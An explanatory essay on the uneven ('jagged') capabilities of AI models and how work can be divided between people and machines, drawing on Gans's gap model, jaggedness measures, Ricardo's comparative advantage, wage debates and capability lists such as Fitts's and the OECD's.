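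Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker's limit is 6 metres, the engineer's average wrongly suggests that the bridge is safe.

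The walker's figure is less than double the engineer's because the gaps on the bridge vary less than the gaps between randomly scattered points. In general, the experienced gap equals the average gap multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the experienced gap is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. For randomly scattered points, CV is 1, so the experienced gap is double the average.

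A benchmark that takes one question from each gap understates the error users experience, because it counts a small, well-covered topic as heavily as a large, poorly covered one. If points are scattered randomly with density λ, the benchmark's average error is 1/(6λ), while users experience twice that, 1/(3λ). A company can avoid the problem by testing a model on a random sample of its own incoming work.

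### More known points, or a map of the gaps

Gans treats scaling, meaning more data, computing and engineering effort, as an increase in λ. Doubling λ halves the gaps on average, so the machine gets better everywhere but stays just as uneven relative to its average. The bridge's spans become 1 and 4 metres, and the average experienced span falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the experienced average is still 36% above the engineer's.

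Spacing the supports more evenly also helps. With the same number of supports, the engineer could have made every span 5 metres, so the experienced average would also be 5 metres. Reaching that average with the old pattern would take 36% more supports. For a developer, even spacing means finding the areas where the model is worst and collecting training data there.

Users can also gain from learning where the gaps are, even if the machine doesn't change. In Gans's model, a perfect answer is worth 1 and not using the machine is worth 0. Error reduces the value by σ²/*q*, where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to check. Users who can't see the gaps must rely on the machine for everything or nothing, and it is worth using only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). Users who can see the gaps rely on it only where σ² is below *q*.

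A user whose tolerance is half that threshold would lose an average of 1 per task by relying on every answer. Gans's formulas imply that if this user could see the gaps perfectly, they would rely on the machine for about 35% of tasks and gain about 0.18 per task overall. Passing individual tasks between machine and person can therefore be worthwhile even when relying on the machine for every task would lead to a loss.

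The result about scaling depends on Gans's assumption that extra points fall at random, like the earlier ones, so their relative unevenness cannot change. The gaps may become more regular if developers aim new training data at known failures, or less regular if they concentrate on subjects that are already well covered. Karpathy describes something like the second case in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), where he writes that laboratories inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks. A model trained this way would look best on the kinds of tasks people use to test it.

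The doubling also depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. People write most about what they do most often, so training data is probably densest around common tasks. Users with common tasks would then fall into long gaps less often than the model predicts, and users with rare tasks more often. Real tasks also differ in many ways at once, so they cannot be arranged on a single line. Gans argues that with more dimensions, users would still meet the large gaps disproportionately often, although the formula for the error would change.

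Selective use is also hard in practice. Nobody can observe σ² for a real language model, and the models' own stated confidence has been a poor guide. Gans notes that the benefit of selective use shrinks as the signal of reliability gets noisier, and that learning from experience where a model is reliable is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

### Evidence from 2026

The model explains unevenness between tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds of unevenness that researchers have found. The last column of the table gives the consequence for a capability list.

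| Unevenness across | Finding | Consequence for a list |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | AI helps people with some tasks and makes them worse at others | One entry cannot cover a whole function |
| Model size | Larger models do worse on certain tests | A bigger version needs its own test |
| Reasoning effort | Longer reasoning can lower accuracy | The entry must state the setting |
| Problem complexity | Accuracy can collapse suddenly past a certain point | Success on simple cases may not carry over to harder ones |
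| Behaviour | Small differences in the values set for a model lead to large differences in what it does | Two similar models may need separate entries |

The finding on size contradicts part of Gans's model, in which extra coverage can never make any task worse. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra unexpectedly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

Mathur and colleagues also ran their own test of 30 versions of 19 models, using 155 open scientific questions such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too close to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas. The stronger models varied more from question to question, producing a very large number of ideas on some and very few on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in nanoscience, although the two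 fields overlap.

The wider spread among stronger models may partly reflect their higher averages, so it is limited evidence that they are more uneven. A model that averages three ideas can't fall far below its average, because the count can't go below zero, while a model that averages 30 can fall much further. The spread would have to grow faster than the average to show that stronger models are more uneven. Some of the variation may also come from the judge, which was another language model. Still, different models were strong in different fields, and combinations of several models scored higher than any of their members.

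Reliability on long jobs shows a similar pattern. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's finding that models' results on coding tasks fit a constant risk of failure per unit of working time. At a constant risk, a model that completes half of all jobs that take a skilled person 16 hours would complete 80% of jobs that take about five hours and 99% of jobs that take about 14 minutes. When *Cognitive Dark Matter* repeated the analysis for newer models, success fell less steeply with job length but was still far from the human pattern. Most of the recent progress came from fewer errors per step, which lengthens the jobs a model can complete at every success rate, much as scaling shrinks all of Gans's gaps together.

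The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also calls the abilities of general-purpose AI jagged. It reports that simple errors can derail these systems during long projects, and that they still produce false statements and give inconsistent answers to identical or similar inputs. It concludes that a single measure can hardly capture what they can do. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cautions governments that an excellent benchmark score doesn't make a system reliable enough for an institution. Robots have washed greasy pans and folded towels for paying customers, so the safety report's statement that AI could not yet work with robotic parts to do basic housework is too sweeping.

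It is hard to establish why a large model fails at particular tasks, because researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the model computes them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoids this problem with a small artificial task. A network receives a series of boards with records on them and has to predict a category for the next board. The right prediction depends on a sum from the current board and on a mode carried over from earlier ones. Learning to predict gave the network only a patchy ability to compute the sums, which explained some, but not all, of its wrong predictions. If large models work in a similar way, a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell that a step behind it is weak.

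### Whether the unevenness is fading

Many well-known gaps have closed or narrowed sharply, as on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If the rest do the same, a designer might reasonably treat uneven capability as a temporary problem.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose an index of how uneven a model's capabilities are relative to people's. They first convert the model's score on each test into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the human average. They cap this number at, for instance, 3 in either direction so that one extreme score can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting numbers. It is zero if the model is the same number of standard deviations above the human average on every test, or the same number below it on every test.

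They work through an example with two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Grid puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both and less uneven. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. The tests push the index down as scores approach the maximum, so a falling index can mean that a model has reached the limits of the tests. The mathematics competition has 15 problems, and the older model already averaged 13.2, so most of the room for improvement was in the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of about 0.47 whatever its real strengths. The cap has a similar effect, since a model far above people on everything scores 3 on every test and counts as perfectly smooth.

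Newer tests still find large gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, with five questions of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models with 10.6%, scoring zero on 11 of the 17 kinds, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The gap is too large to be explained by the study's small size. Stronger models have come out since July and may do better.

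The closing gaps and the new ones do not establish whether models are becoming more even overall, because the choice of tasks biases this evidence, as it does the evidence for Moravec's paradox. Researchers write new tests around tasks that models fail, and developers then work on closing those gaps. It would be fairer to test successive models on a fixed random sample of real work and record how their errors cluster. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might train away its own weaknesses.

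If machine capability became more even, people dividing up work would still face unforeseen failures for a time. A clerk who finds a mistake in every fifth answer keeps checking. If the rate falls to one in 500, the clerk will probably stop checking and miss the next mistake. That may be acceptable for product descriptions, but for drug doses one unnoticed error in 500 may still be too many, and because errors are rarer, the hospital has less experience of where they occur.

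### Human ability is uneven too

Karpathy also pointed out that human intelligence is "jagged in its own different way". A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at statistics, and nearly everyone is bad at multiplying large numbers in their head. Morris and colleagues account for this by defining a model as jagged only where its pattern of strengths differs from the average of many people. A model that was good at recognizing faces and bad at long multiplication would therefore count as smooth.

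On this view, part of the problem lies in our expectations. A manager who hires an accountant assumes, without testing it, that the accountant can count the rows in a table, because people who can do accounting can almost always count. A model that scores well on accounting may still miscount the rows. Qualifications and job interviews rely on such links between human abilities, and so does a capability list when it uses one word for a whole function.

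Users may find it harder to learn a model's weak spots than a colleague's, because they start with a lifetime of experience with people and much less with any particular model. What they learn may also not carry over to a different model or to the next version of the same one. Hospital staff may work with the same surgeon for 20 years, but they have to find out again where a model fails each time its developer replaces it, which may be within months.

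## Absolute and comparative advantage in dividing work

Even a designer who knew exactly where a model fails would need a rule for dividing work between the model and people. The simplest rule is to assign each task to the party with an absolute advantage in it, meaning the one that does it better or with fewer resources.

Suppose an office has to write reports and check them. In an hour, a machine can write 60 reports or check 30, and a person can write 2 reports or check 6. Assume for now that their work is equally good.

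| | Reports per hour | Checks per hour | Reports given up for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 6 | 1/3 |

The machine is 30 times as fast at writing and five times as fast at checking, so the rule gives it both functions. The rule always left people something to do when machines led at only some items on a list, but if machines lead at every item, it leaves people nothing, even where the lead is small and the machine could be doing more valuable work.

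### Ricardo's alternative

In the early nineteenth century the economist David Ricardo explained trade between countries by a different rule, which compares opportunity costs. The opportunity cost of a task is the other output that a party gives up to do it. The machine gives up 60 reports to make 30 checks, or 2 reports per check. The person gives up 2 reports to make 6 checks, or a third of a report per check. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in checking, despite being slower at it, and the machine has one in writing.

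Suppose every report needs one check. Working alone, the machine takes one minute to write a report and two to check it, so it finishes 20 an hour. If a person helps with the writing, the total rises to about 20.7. If the person checks reports instead, it rises to 24, because the person's six checks an hour free 12 minutes of machine time, enough to write and check four more reports.

The machine still makes 18 of those 24 checks. An office that gave the person all the checking would finish only six reports an hour and leave the machine idle for 54 minutes of each hour. The office would need ten people to check everything the machine could write. Comparative advantage shows where an extra hour of a person's time is most useful, not which whole functions to assign to people.

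Comparative advantage can also shift without any change in the person. If a new version of the machine makes 300 checks an hour but still writes 60 reports, a check takes it only a fifth as long as a report. The person should then write the reports, even though the machine still writes them 30 times as fast.

Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) follows this reasoning from Ricardo's time into the computer age. Charles Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, applied it to needle making. A worker who could earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend time turning a wheel, because someone else would do that for sixpence a day, a sixteenth of eight shillings.

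Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, applied comparative advantage to people and computers in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He predicted that well within 25 years machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organization, but he still expected organizations to employ people. If computers were 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he expected bookkeepers to become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one. If computers were 100 times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, executives would handle the grievances. He added that this comparison held "the quality of the decisions" constant.

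Langlois concludes that people will end up doing work that suits their evolved abilities, such as using judgment in surprising situations and moving around, while machines do well-defined tasks. He bases this on economics rather than on any limit to artificial intelligence, since he expects specialized machines to remain the ones worth building. General-purpose language models have made that less likely. An hour of computing can now be used to write reports, check work or do many other tasks, so the machine's opportunity cost depends on what else its owner could use it for.

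An argument that starts from comparative advantage can easily revert to absolute advantage. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* begins with Simon's rule, that people and machines will do the work in which they are relatively more productive, but ends by reserving for people the tasks "which can only be done by people". Simon's rule applies even when people have no such tasks, as with the person in the office.

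### How much the person can be paid

Let *c* be the cost of an hour of machine time and *w* the person's hourly wage. If the machine makes *m* checks an hour and the person makes *h*, a check costs *c*/*m* by machine and *w*/*h* by hand. The person is cheaper when *w*/*h* < *c*/*m*, or

*w* < *c* × (*h*/*m*).

For checking, *h*/*m* is 6/30, so the wage must be below 0.2*c*. That is $40 an hour if machine time costs $200 an hour, and $1 if it costs $5. For writing, *h*/*m* is 2/60, so the corresponding wage limits are about $6.67 and 17 cents. The person can earn the most at the task with the highest ratio of human to machine output, which is where their comparative advantage lies.

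The right value of *c* depends on how else the machine could be used, so it may differ from the billed price. If the machine is fully booked, an hour of checking costs the value of what the machine would otherwise have produced. If the machine would otherwise stand idle, the hour costs little more than electricity, and the wage limit falls almost to zero. For an office that can rent as much machine time as it wants, the right value is the rental price.

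If machine time costs $200 an hour, Simon's figures imply that a bookkeeper could earn at most 20 cents an hour and a stenographer at most $2. A person would do better taking dictation, but could not live on either wage.

Current prices are often just as unfavorable to human workers. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of AI models with researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 3% as much as the experts. A designer who wants to keep a person in such a job will usually need a reason other than scarce machine time.

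### The dispute over scarce computing capacity

Economists and technologists disagree about whether *c* will stay high enough to keep people in well-paid work. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that it could, even if AI becomes better than people at everything. His argument depends on something limiting the amount of AI without also limiting people. His main candidate is compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on.

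Smith imagines an AI doctor whose hour-long appointment uses one unit of compute and creates $1,000 of value, compared with $200 for a human doctor. The same compute could create $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would therefore lose $1,000, so the human doctor should see the patient. Smith argues that this holds even if compute gets cheaper, because abundant AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses and therefore the opportunity cost of using it for anything else.

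The example depends on engineering staying worth $2,000. The most valuable projects get finished first, so as AI does more engineering, the value of the next project may drop below $1,000. Compute would then move into medicine as well.

Restrepo (2025) models this problem in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, assumes that machines can do all valuable work with enough compute, and that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and logistics as examples. If AI did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, AI's part would keep expanding while the human part stayed fixed. To keep growing, the economy would have to use compute for the human part too.

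This is consistent with Ricardo. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods. The machine in the office does the same when it writes all the reports and does most of the checking.

In the long run, wages for people who share bottleneck work with AI settle at

*W* = *A* × CEU,

where *A* is the value of one unit of compute. CEU, for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to reproduce a person's work on whichever of their tasks takes the most compute. This is the office's wage limit applied to a whole economy. An hour of human checking replaces 0.2 machine hours and an hour of writing replaces a thirtieth, so the person's CEU is 0.2 machine hours. People doing work that the economy does not need for growth, and has not automated, earn less than this limit, because otherwise it would pay to automate them.

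Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task stops falling at some level above zero. If that requirement kept falling toward zero while the value of compute stayed the same, the wage limit would fall toward zero too. Nobody knows what that level is. Restrepo compares the world's computing capacity with estimates of the brain's, but a model may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

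His model nevertheless implies that total wages would not fall below their level before such AI arrived. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In the model, the economy uses workers efficiently, so they must already contribute at least that much outside the zone. Workers in particular occupations can still lose heavily, and labor's share of income falls to zero because income from compute keeps growing.

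Restrepo's basic model also contradicts Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of compute rises without limit, since *A* settles at a constant. Restrepo then extends the model so that AI can do scientific research and technology multiplies the output of both compute and people. In that version, his formula implies that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. Smith's claim therefore holds only if technology keeps improving as compute grows.

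The argument about a zone without AI fails if the zone needs something that AI also needs, such as land or energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, makes such shared inputs his decisive assumption. He treats each AI copy as an additional worker. If *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *T* is the level of technology, output is *TL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, and the wage is what one more worker adds:

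*aTL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ.

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, a tenfold increase in labor cuts the wage by 60% if capital and technology stay the same. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage does not change. If production also depends on a fixed amount of land, with *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital halves the wage unless technology doubles.

Barnett thinks technology may keep up for many years but must eventually approach physical limits. Competition would then push wages toward the cost of running an AI, which may be less than a person needs for food. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He did not derive these estimates from the formula.

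Comparative advantage does not rule out this outcome, because it ensures only that some work remains in which a person gives up less than a machine would. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also argues that the principle implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. But low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect other income, such as returns on investments, to make most people much better off under full automation, though this depends on people having such income.

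Smith and Barnett agree more than their titles suggest. Smith concedes that comparative advantage did not save horses, because they competed with motor vehicles for urban land and human care, and that people could lose out in the same way if AI's owners bid up the price of energy. When he republished the essay two years later, he described it as an argument for some limit on data centers. But he doesn't think energy is the main constraint on compute. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years while energy prices have changed little, so he infers that most of the cost comes from bottlenecks that affect only chips.

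The effect on wages depends on what will limit the number of AI copies. Wages are protected if the limit is expensive chip factories, which people do not need to live, but not if it is land or energy, which they do need. Barnett's long-run case seems stronger, since investment can expand chip factories. It is less informative about the next 10 or 20 years, which is as far ahead as many designers have to plan.

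The dispute also depends on whether any necessary tasks remain that only people can do. Smith discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which highly paid human work is limited to a shrinking set of tasks that AI cannot do. When machines take over the last of these tasks, wages fall suddenly and sharply, though not to zero.

In the office example, suppose only people can check reports, and each checked report is worth $15. A person checks six reports an hour, worth $90 in total, and the machine takes six minutes to write them. The office could pay the person up to $70 an hour if machine time costs $200 an hour, and up to $89.50 if it costs $5. Cheaper machine time raises this wage limit as long as only people can check. Once the machine can also check reports, the limit with machine time at $5 an hour falls from $89.50 to $1.

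No economy has yet reached the conditions these models describe, so the available evidence concerns earlier stages, in which people still have many tasks to move into. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports declines of 20 to 50% in demand for skills such as writing and translation on online labor markets, but effects of less than 1% in Denmark. In the most extreme projection to 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while employment shifts to other occupations, where wages grow faster.

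### What the comparison leaves out for a designer

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that eventually break down. Several of them already fail in an ordinary office.

The example assumes that human and machine checks are equally good. Suppose instead that people catch 90% of errors and the machine catches 60%. The designer should then count errors caught, and the ratio of human to machine output becomes (6 × 0.9)/(30 × 0.6), or 0.3. At $200 an hour for machine time, the wage limit rises from $40 to $60. If the machine catches 90% and people catch 60%, the limit falls to about $27. In practice, adding a human check may not improve the final result, since people can also overlook errors or reject correct work.

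Even this adjustment assumes that extra machine checks can make up for their lower quality. If the machine misses the same errors every time, running it again will not find them. The wage limit then depends on the value of catching those errors and hardly at all on the price of machine time. Restrepo, by contrast, assumes that enough compute can overcome any shortfall in quality, even in a therapist's human touch. That may be true of some future system, but a designer has to test whether it is true of the system they can buy now.

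**Hand-over costs.** Moving a report between the machine and the person takes time. The machine may have to write a summary and gather the sources, and the person has to open the case and work out what it is about. If this takes *s* minutes of machine time and *t* minutes of the person's time per report, each human check saves 2 − *s* minutes of machine time and takes the person 10 + *t* minutes. The condition becomes

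*w* < *c* × (2 − *s*)/(10 + *t*).

| Machine minutes per hand-over | Extra human minutes | Wage limit, machine at $200 an hour | Wage limit, machine at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| 0 | 5 | $26.67 | $0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 5 | $13.33 | $0.33 |
| 2 | Any | $0 | $0 |

The machine can check a report itself in two minutes. If preparing the report for a person also takes it two minutes, handing over the check saves no machine time, and the person is not worth using even for free. The person's help raises production from 20 checked reports an hour to 24 if hand-overs take no machine time, and to 22 if each takes one minute. If each takes two minutes, production stays at 20.

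A smaller cost can also cancel the gain when the person is paid. At $30 an hour, a human check costs $5, while a machine check at $200 an hour costs $6.67. If the human check takes an extra 3 minutes and 20 seconds, the $1.67 saving disappears.

Batching can help because people lose time when they switch between activities. Langlois quotes the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who explained the benefits of specialization partly by this lost time. If it takes 20 minutes to settle into checking, that adds five minutes per report in a batch of four but only half a minute in a batch of 40. With machine time at $200 an hour and no other hand-over costs, the larger batch raises the wage limit from $26.67 to about $38. However, some reports wait longer, which may not be acceptable if the work is urgent.

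A check is useful only if someone fixes the errors it finds. Suppose one report in ten is wrong and the person takes 30 minutes to rewrite it. Rewriting then adds an average of three minutes to each ten-minute check. The machine would have needed two minutes for the check and an average of a tenth of a minute for the rewriting, so the wage limit falls from $40 to about $32. The office should have the person mark the errors and the machine rewrite the reports, if it can do so correctly from the person's notes.

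Reviewing work can also take much longer than producing it, as it did with GPT-5 in OpenAI's GDPval study, so the designer has to count the review time too.

**Tasks that cannot be separated.** Comparative advantage assumes that the parties can divide the work however they like. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that an advantage in separate tasks has to hold for the job as a whole. If a job requires the person to spend half of each hour writing, for example to stay familiar with the subject, an hour of their work replaces about seven minutes of machine time instead of 12, and the highest hourly wage worth paying drops from $40 to about $23.

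Waiting for the human can waste even more of the machine's time. If the machine has to wait ten minutes for each human check, it gives up ten reports' worth of writing to save two. It can avoid most of that loss by working on unrelated reports while it waits, but not if each report builds on the one before.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say the complexity of work depends on four features: the knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, its dependence on other tasks and its need for context. They found that more than 70% of experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. The studies covered different tasks and workers, so the effort of handing over work may explain only part of the difference. Still, a designer who uses human-to-machine output ratios from a controlled trial should expect smaller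 gains in a working office.

Sometimes a machine does not fit the existing list of tasks. In the nineteenth century, households around Jönköping in Sweden made matches by hand, with separate workers cutting the wood, gluing the boxes and coating the tips. Langlois describes how Alexander Lagerman, hired by a local factory in 1870, built machines that combined many of these tasks, often in a very different sequence. Comparing people and machines on each of the old tasks would have assumed a way of making matches that the new machines did not use.

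## Lists for knowledge work and organisational decisions

Fitts and colleagues had pilots and air traffic controllers in mind. Office work consists mostly of reading, estimating and deciding, and since 2002 researchers have drawn up new lists to help divide this work between people and machines. Many still compare the abilities of the two, but others start from how people and machines depend on each other, how uncertain the situation is, or what people want to keep for themselves.

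### The newer lists

*A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) proposed an "un-Fitts list", which pairs the limits of people and machines with the help each needs from the other. Machines recognize a change only if it fits their ontology, the set of categories they work with, so they need people to repair those categories when the world changes. For example, software that sorts insurance claims into fire, flood and theft has no category for a cyberattack until someone adds one. People perceive much of the world through instruments, so they build machines to keep them informed and correct their perceptions.

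Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, divides work by how uncertain it is. She takes three levels of behaviour from the engineer Jens Rasmussen and adds expertise as a fourth:

- Skills are practised, automatic responses, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude. They are the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable.
- Rules are procedures, such as the checklist for an engine warning light. A machine can follow them if they are well established and tested.
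- Knowledge is needed when no procedure settles what to do. Machines can help by organizing and filtering the data.
- Expertise comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many failures has more of it than one who has flown as long without any. Here the person leads and the machine assists.

A single event can involve several levels. When an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River, while the flight-control system trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best glide speed.

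Two lists concern decisions in organisations. Jarrahi (2018), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, describes such decisions as uncertain, complex and equivocal. Roughly, an uncertain decision lacks information, a complex one has many interacting parts, and an equivocal one allows several readings of the same facts. Jarrahi expects AI to help most with complexity, and people to contribute more on uncertainty and equivocality.

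In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh compare human and AI decisions on five points: how precisely the options can be specified, how many there are, how quickly the decision must be made, how easily people can interpret it, and whether repeating the process gives the same result. They then offer three structures. An organisation can delegate the whole decision to AI, have a person and AI act in sequence, in either order, or combine their separate decisions, as in a vote.

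In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks. Each respondent rated one task for motivation, difficulty, risk and trust in AI, then chose one of four levels of AI involvement, from no AI to full automation.

In *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, Loaiza and Rigobon (2025) propose five capabilities that AI will "never" be able to replace: empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope (EPOCH). According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings*, they sorted about 19,000 tasks from a US database of occupations into 750 clusters. They scored each cluster for risk of automation, potential for augmentation (AI helping the worker) and reliance on EPOCH capabilities.

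The OECD rates AI on nine scales, including language, creativity and manipulation of objects. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines level 1 as problems AI has solved and level 5 as every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Experts rate AI where no suitable test exists.

The table includes two more approaches. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb separate prediction from judgment, and Margondai and colleagues review evidence on where people still have an advantage.

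| List | Date | Basis | Rule for dividing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | 2002 | Theory | Have each party make up for the other's limits |
| Cummings | 2014 | Theory, with examples mostly from aviation | Automate skills and tested rules, and involve people more as uncertainty grows |
| Jarrahi | 2018 | Theory | Use AI for complexity and people more for uncertainty and equivocality |
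| Shrestha and colleagues | 2019 | Theory | Match one of three structures to the features of the decision |
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | 2019 | Economic theory | Machines predict, and people decide what outcomes are worth |
| Lubars and Tan | 2019 | Survey | Follow people's preferences |
| Loaiza and Rigobon | 2024, revised by 2026 | Theory and US task data | Keep people in work that relies on EPOCH capabilities |
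| OECD | 2025, extended in 2026 | Tests and expert ratings | None; compare AI's levels with what an occupation requires |
| Margondai and colleagues | 2026 | Review of published research | Automate bounded, checkable tasks, and have people specify, verify and handle exceptions |

### Prediction and judgment in economics

Suppose an employer gains *B* by interviewing a suitable applicant and loses *C* by interviewing an unsuitable one. If an applicant is suitable with probability *p*, an interview is worthwhile when

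*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Estimating *p* is prediction, but it takes judgment to decide what counts as suitable and how large *B* and *C* are. If *B* is four times *C*, the employer should interview anyone with more than a 20% chance of being suitable. If *B* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%.

According to Margondai and colleagues, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable in some tasks and less valuable in others. The employer's case can show both effects. Suppose 30% of applicants are suitable and the employer can't tell them apart. The employer would then interview everyone under both thresholds, so it doesn't matter which is right. Now suppose a model sorts the applicants into three equal groups, with chances of being suitable of 5%, 15% and 70%. The employer has to know the right threshold to decide whether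 to interview the middle group, so judgment has become more valuable. If a later model predicted suitability perfectly, every applicant would have a chance of 0 or 100%, and the exact threshold would no longer matter, though the employer would still have to define "suitable".

Margondai and colleagues point out that people also use "judgment" for the skill of checking someone else's output. This is an ability that people can lose without practice and that a machine might match. Choosing goals is different because a model would have to follow any change the employer made to the goal, even if it could use the employer's past decisions to predict, perhaps very accurately, what the employer would want.

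### Which claims about ability have lasted

A list entry is a claim about ability if a better machine could make it false. "Machines cannot recognize a new situation" is such a claim, but "someone must answer for this decision" is not.

Several claims of this kind were soon outdated. In 2014 Cummings wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human vision in many respects, and mentioned a program that recognized cats in unlabelled pictures with 15.8% accuracy. A year later a classifier passed the human baseline on ImageNet, although it had learned from labelled photographs. Cummings also claimed that expertise was beyond computers, but qualified this with "for now".

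MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can’t Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* based its list on 30 case studies of people working with AI. The first entry is understanding context. A system that assessed life insurance applicants could not tell whether a patient was taking an anti-nausea drug because of chemotherapy or morning sickness. The article acknowledges that a reader in 2032 might find it "quaintly mistaken", but this example already seems outdated, because a current language model could probably tell from the rest of the medical record.

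Loaiza and Rigobon have a theoretical reason for their "never". They regard AI models as universal approximators, which build complicated functions out of simple ones. They argue that such systems struggle in five situations:

1. The dataset is small.
2. The model has to extrapolate far beyond its training data.
3. Several outcomes are acceptable.
4. The desired outcome is a relationship rather than an answer.
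5. The decision rests on beliefs that differ from what the data suggest.

Later results have weakened the first three claims, which are about ability. Models now work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, and in OpenAI's GDPval study professionals often preferred a model's work on tasks with no single right answer. The theory also doesn't support "never". It may explain why a model makes mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, but developers can add data and build in assumptions that help the model learn from few examples.

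*The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026) now lists such technical approaches beside the five problems. Rigobon notes that for several of the problems, including the choice among justifiable outcomes, someone outside the system has to impose the solution. This is a better argument for human involvement than saying that machines can "never" do something, because it concerns whose values the system should follow.

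MIT Sloan reports that all five EPOCH groups were associated with employment growth between 2016 and 2024, with hope having the largest effect, followed by opinion. Loaiza and Rigobon interpret this as a shift towards more human-intensive work. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and employers may have hired more managers and nurses for reasons unrelated to what machines could do. A high potential for augmentation in tasks was associated with job losses, because each worker could produce more.

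Margondai and colleagues find lasting human advantages in four areas: reliability on long jobs, unfamiliar problems, knowing when one is wrong, and learning efficiently, which they group with physical work. For unfamiliar problems, their chart lists the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 as 4.9%, and they present this gap as more durable than another that had narrowed. That score dates from the test's release in 2025, although their paper is from July 2026. They also say that the best commercial systems were still far below people at the end of 2025. Such a gap can close quickly. Later models have far exceeded 4.9%, and GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, solved nearly all of ARC Prize's newer puzzle games. Margondai and colleagues warn that several gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing, but they kept the old score in a chart headed "durable human advantages".

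The OECD's experts finished their ratings in November 2024, putting AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. Models have since reached a gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, among many other advances. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. Its scales should last longer than its ratings because they describe human abilities, which change slowly, rather than scores on a particular test.

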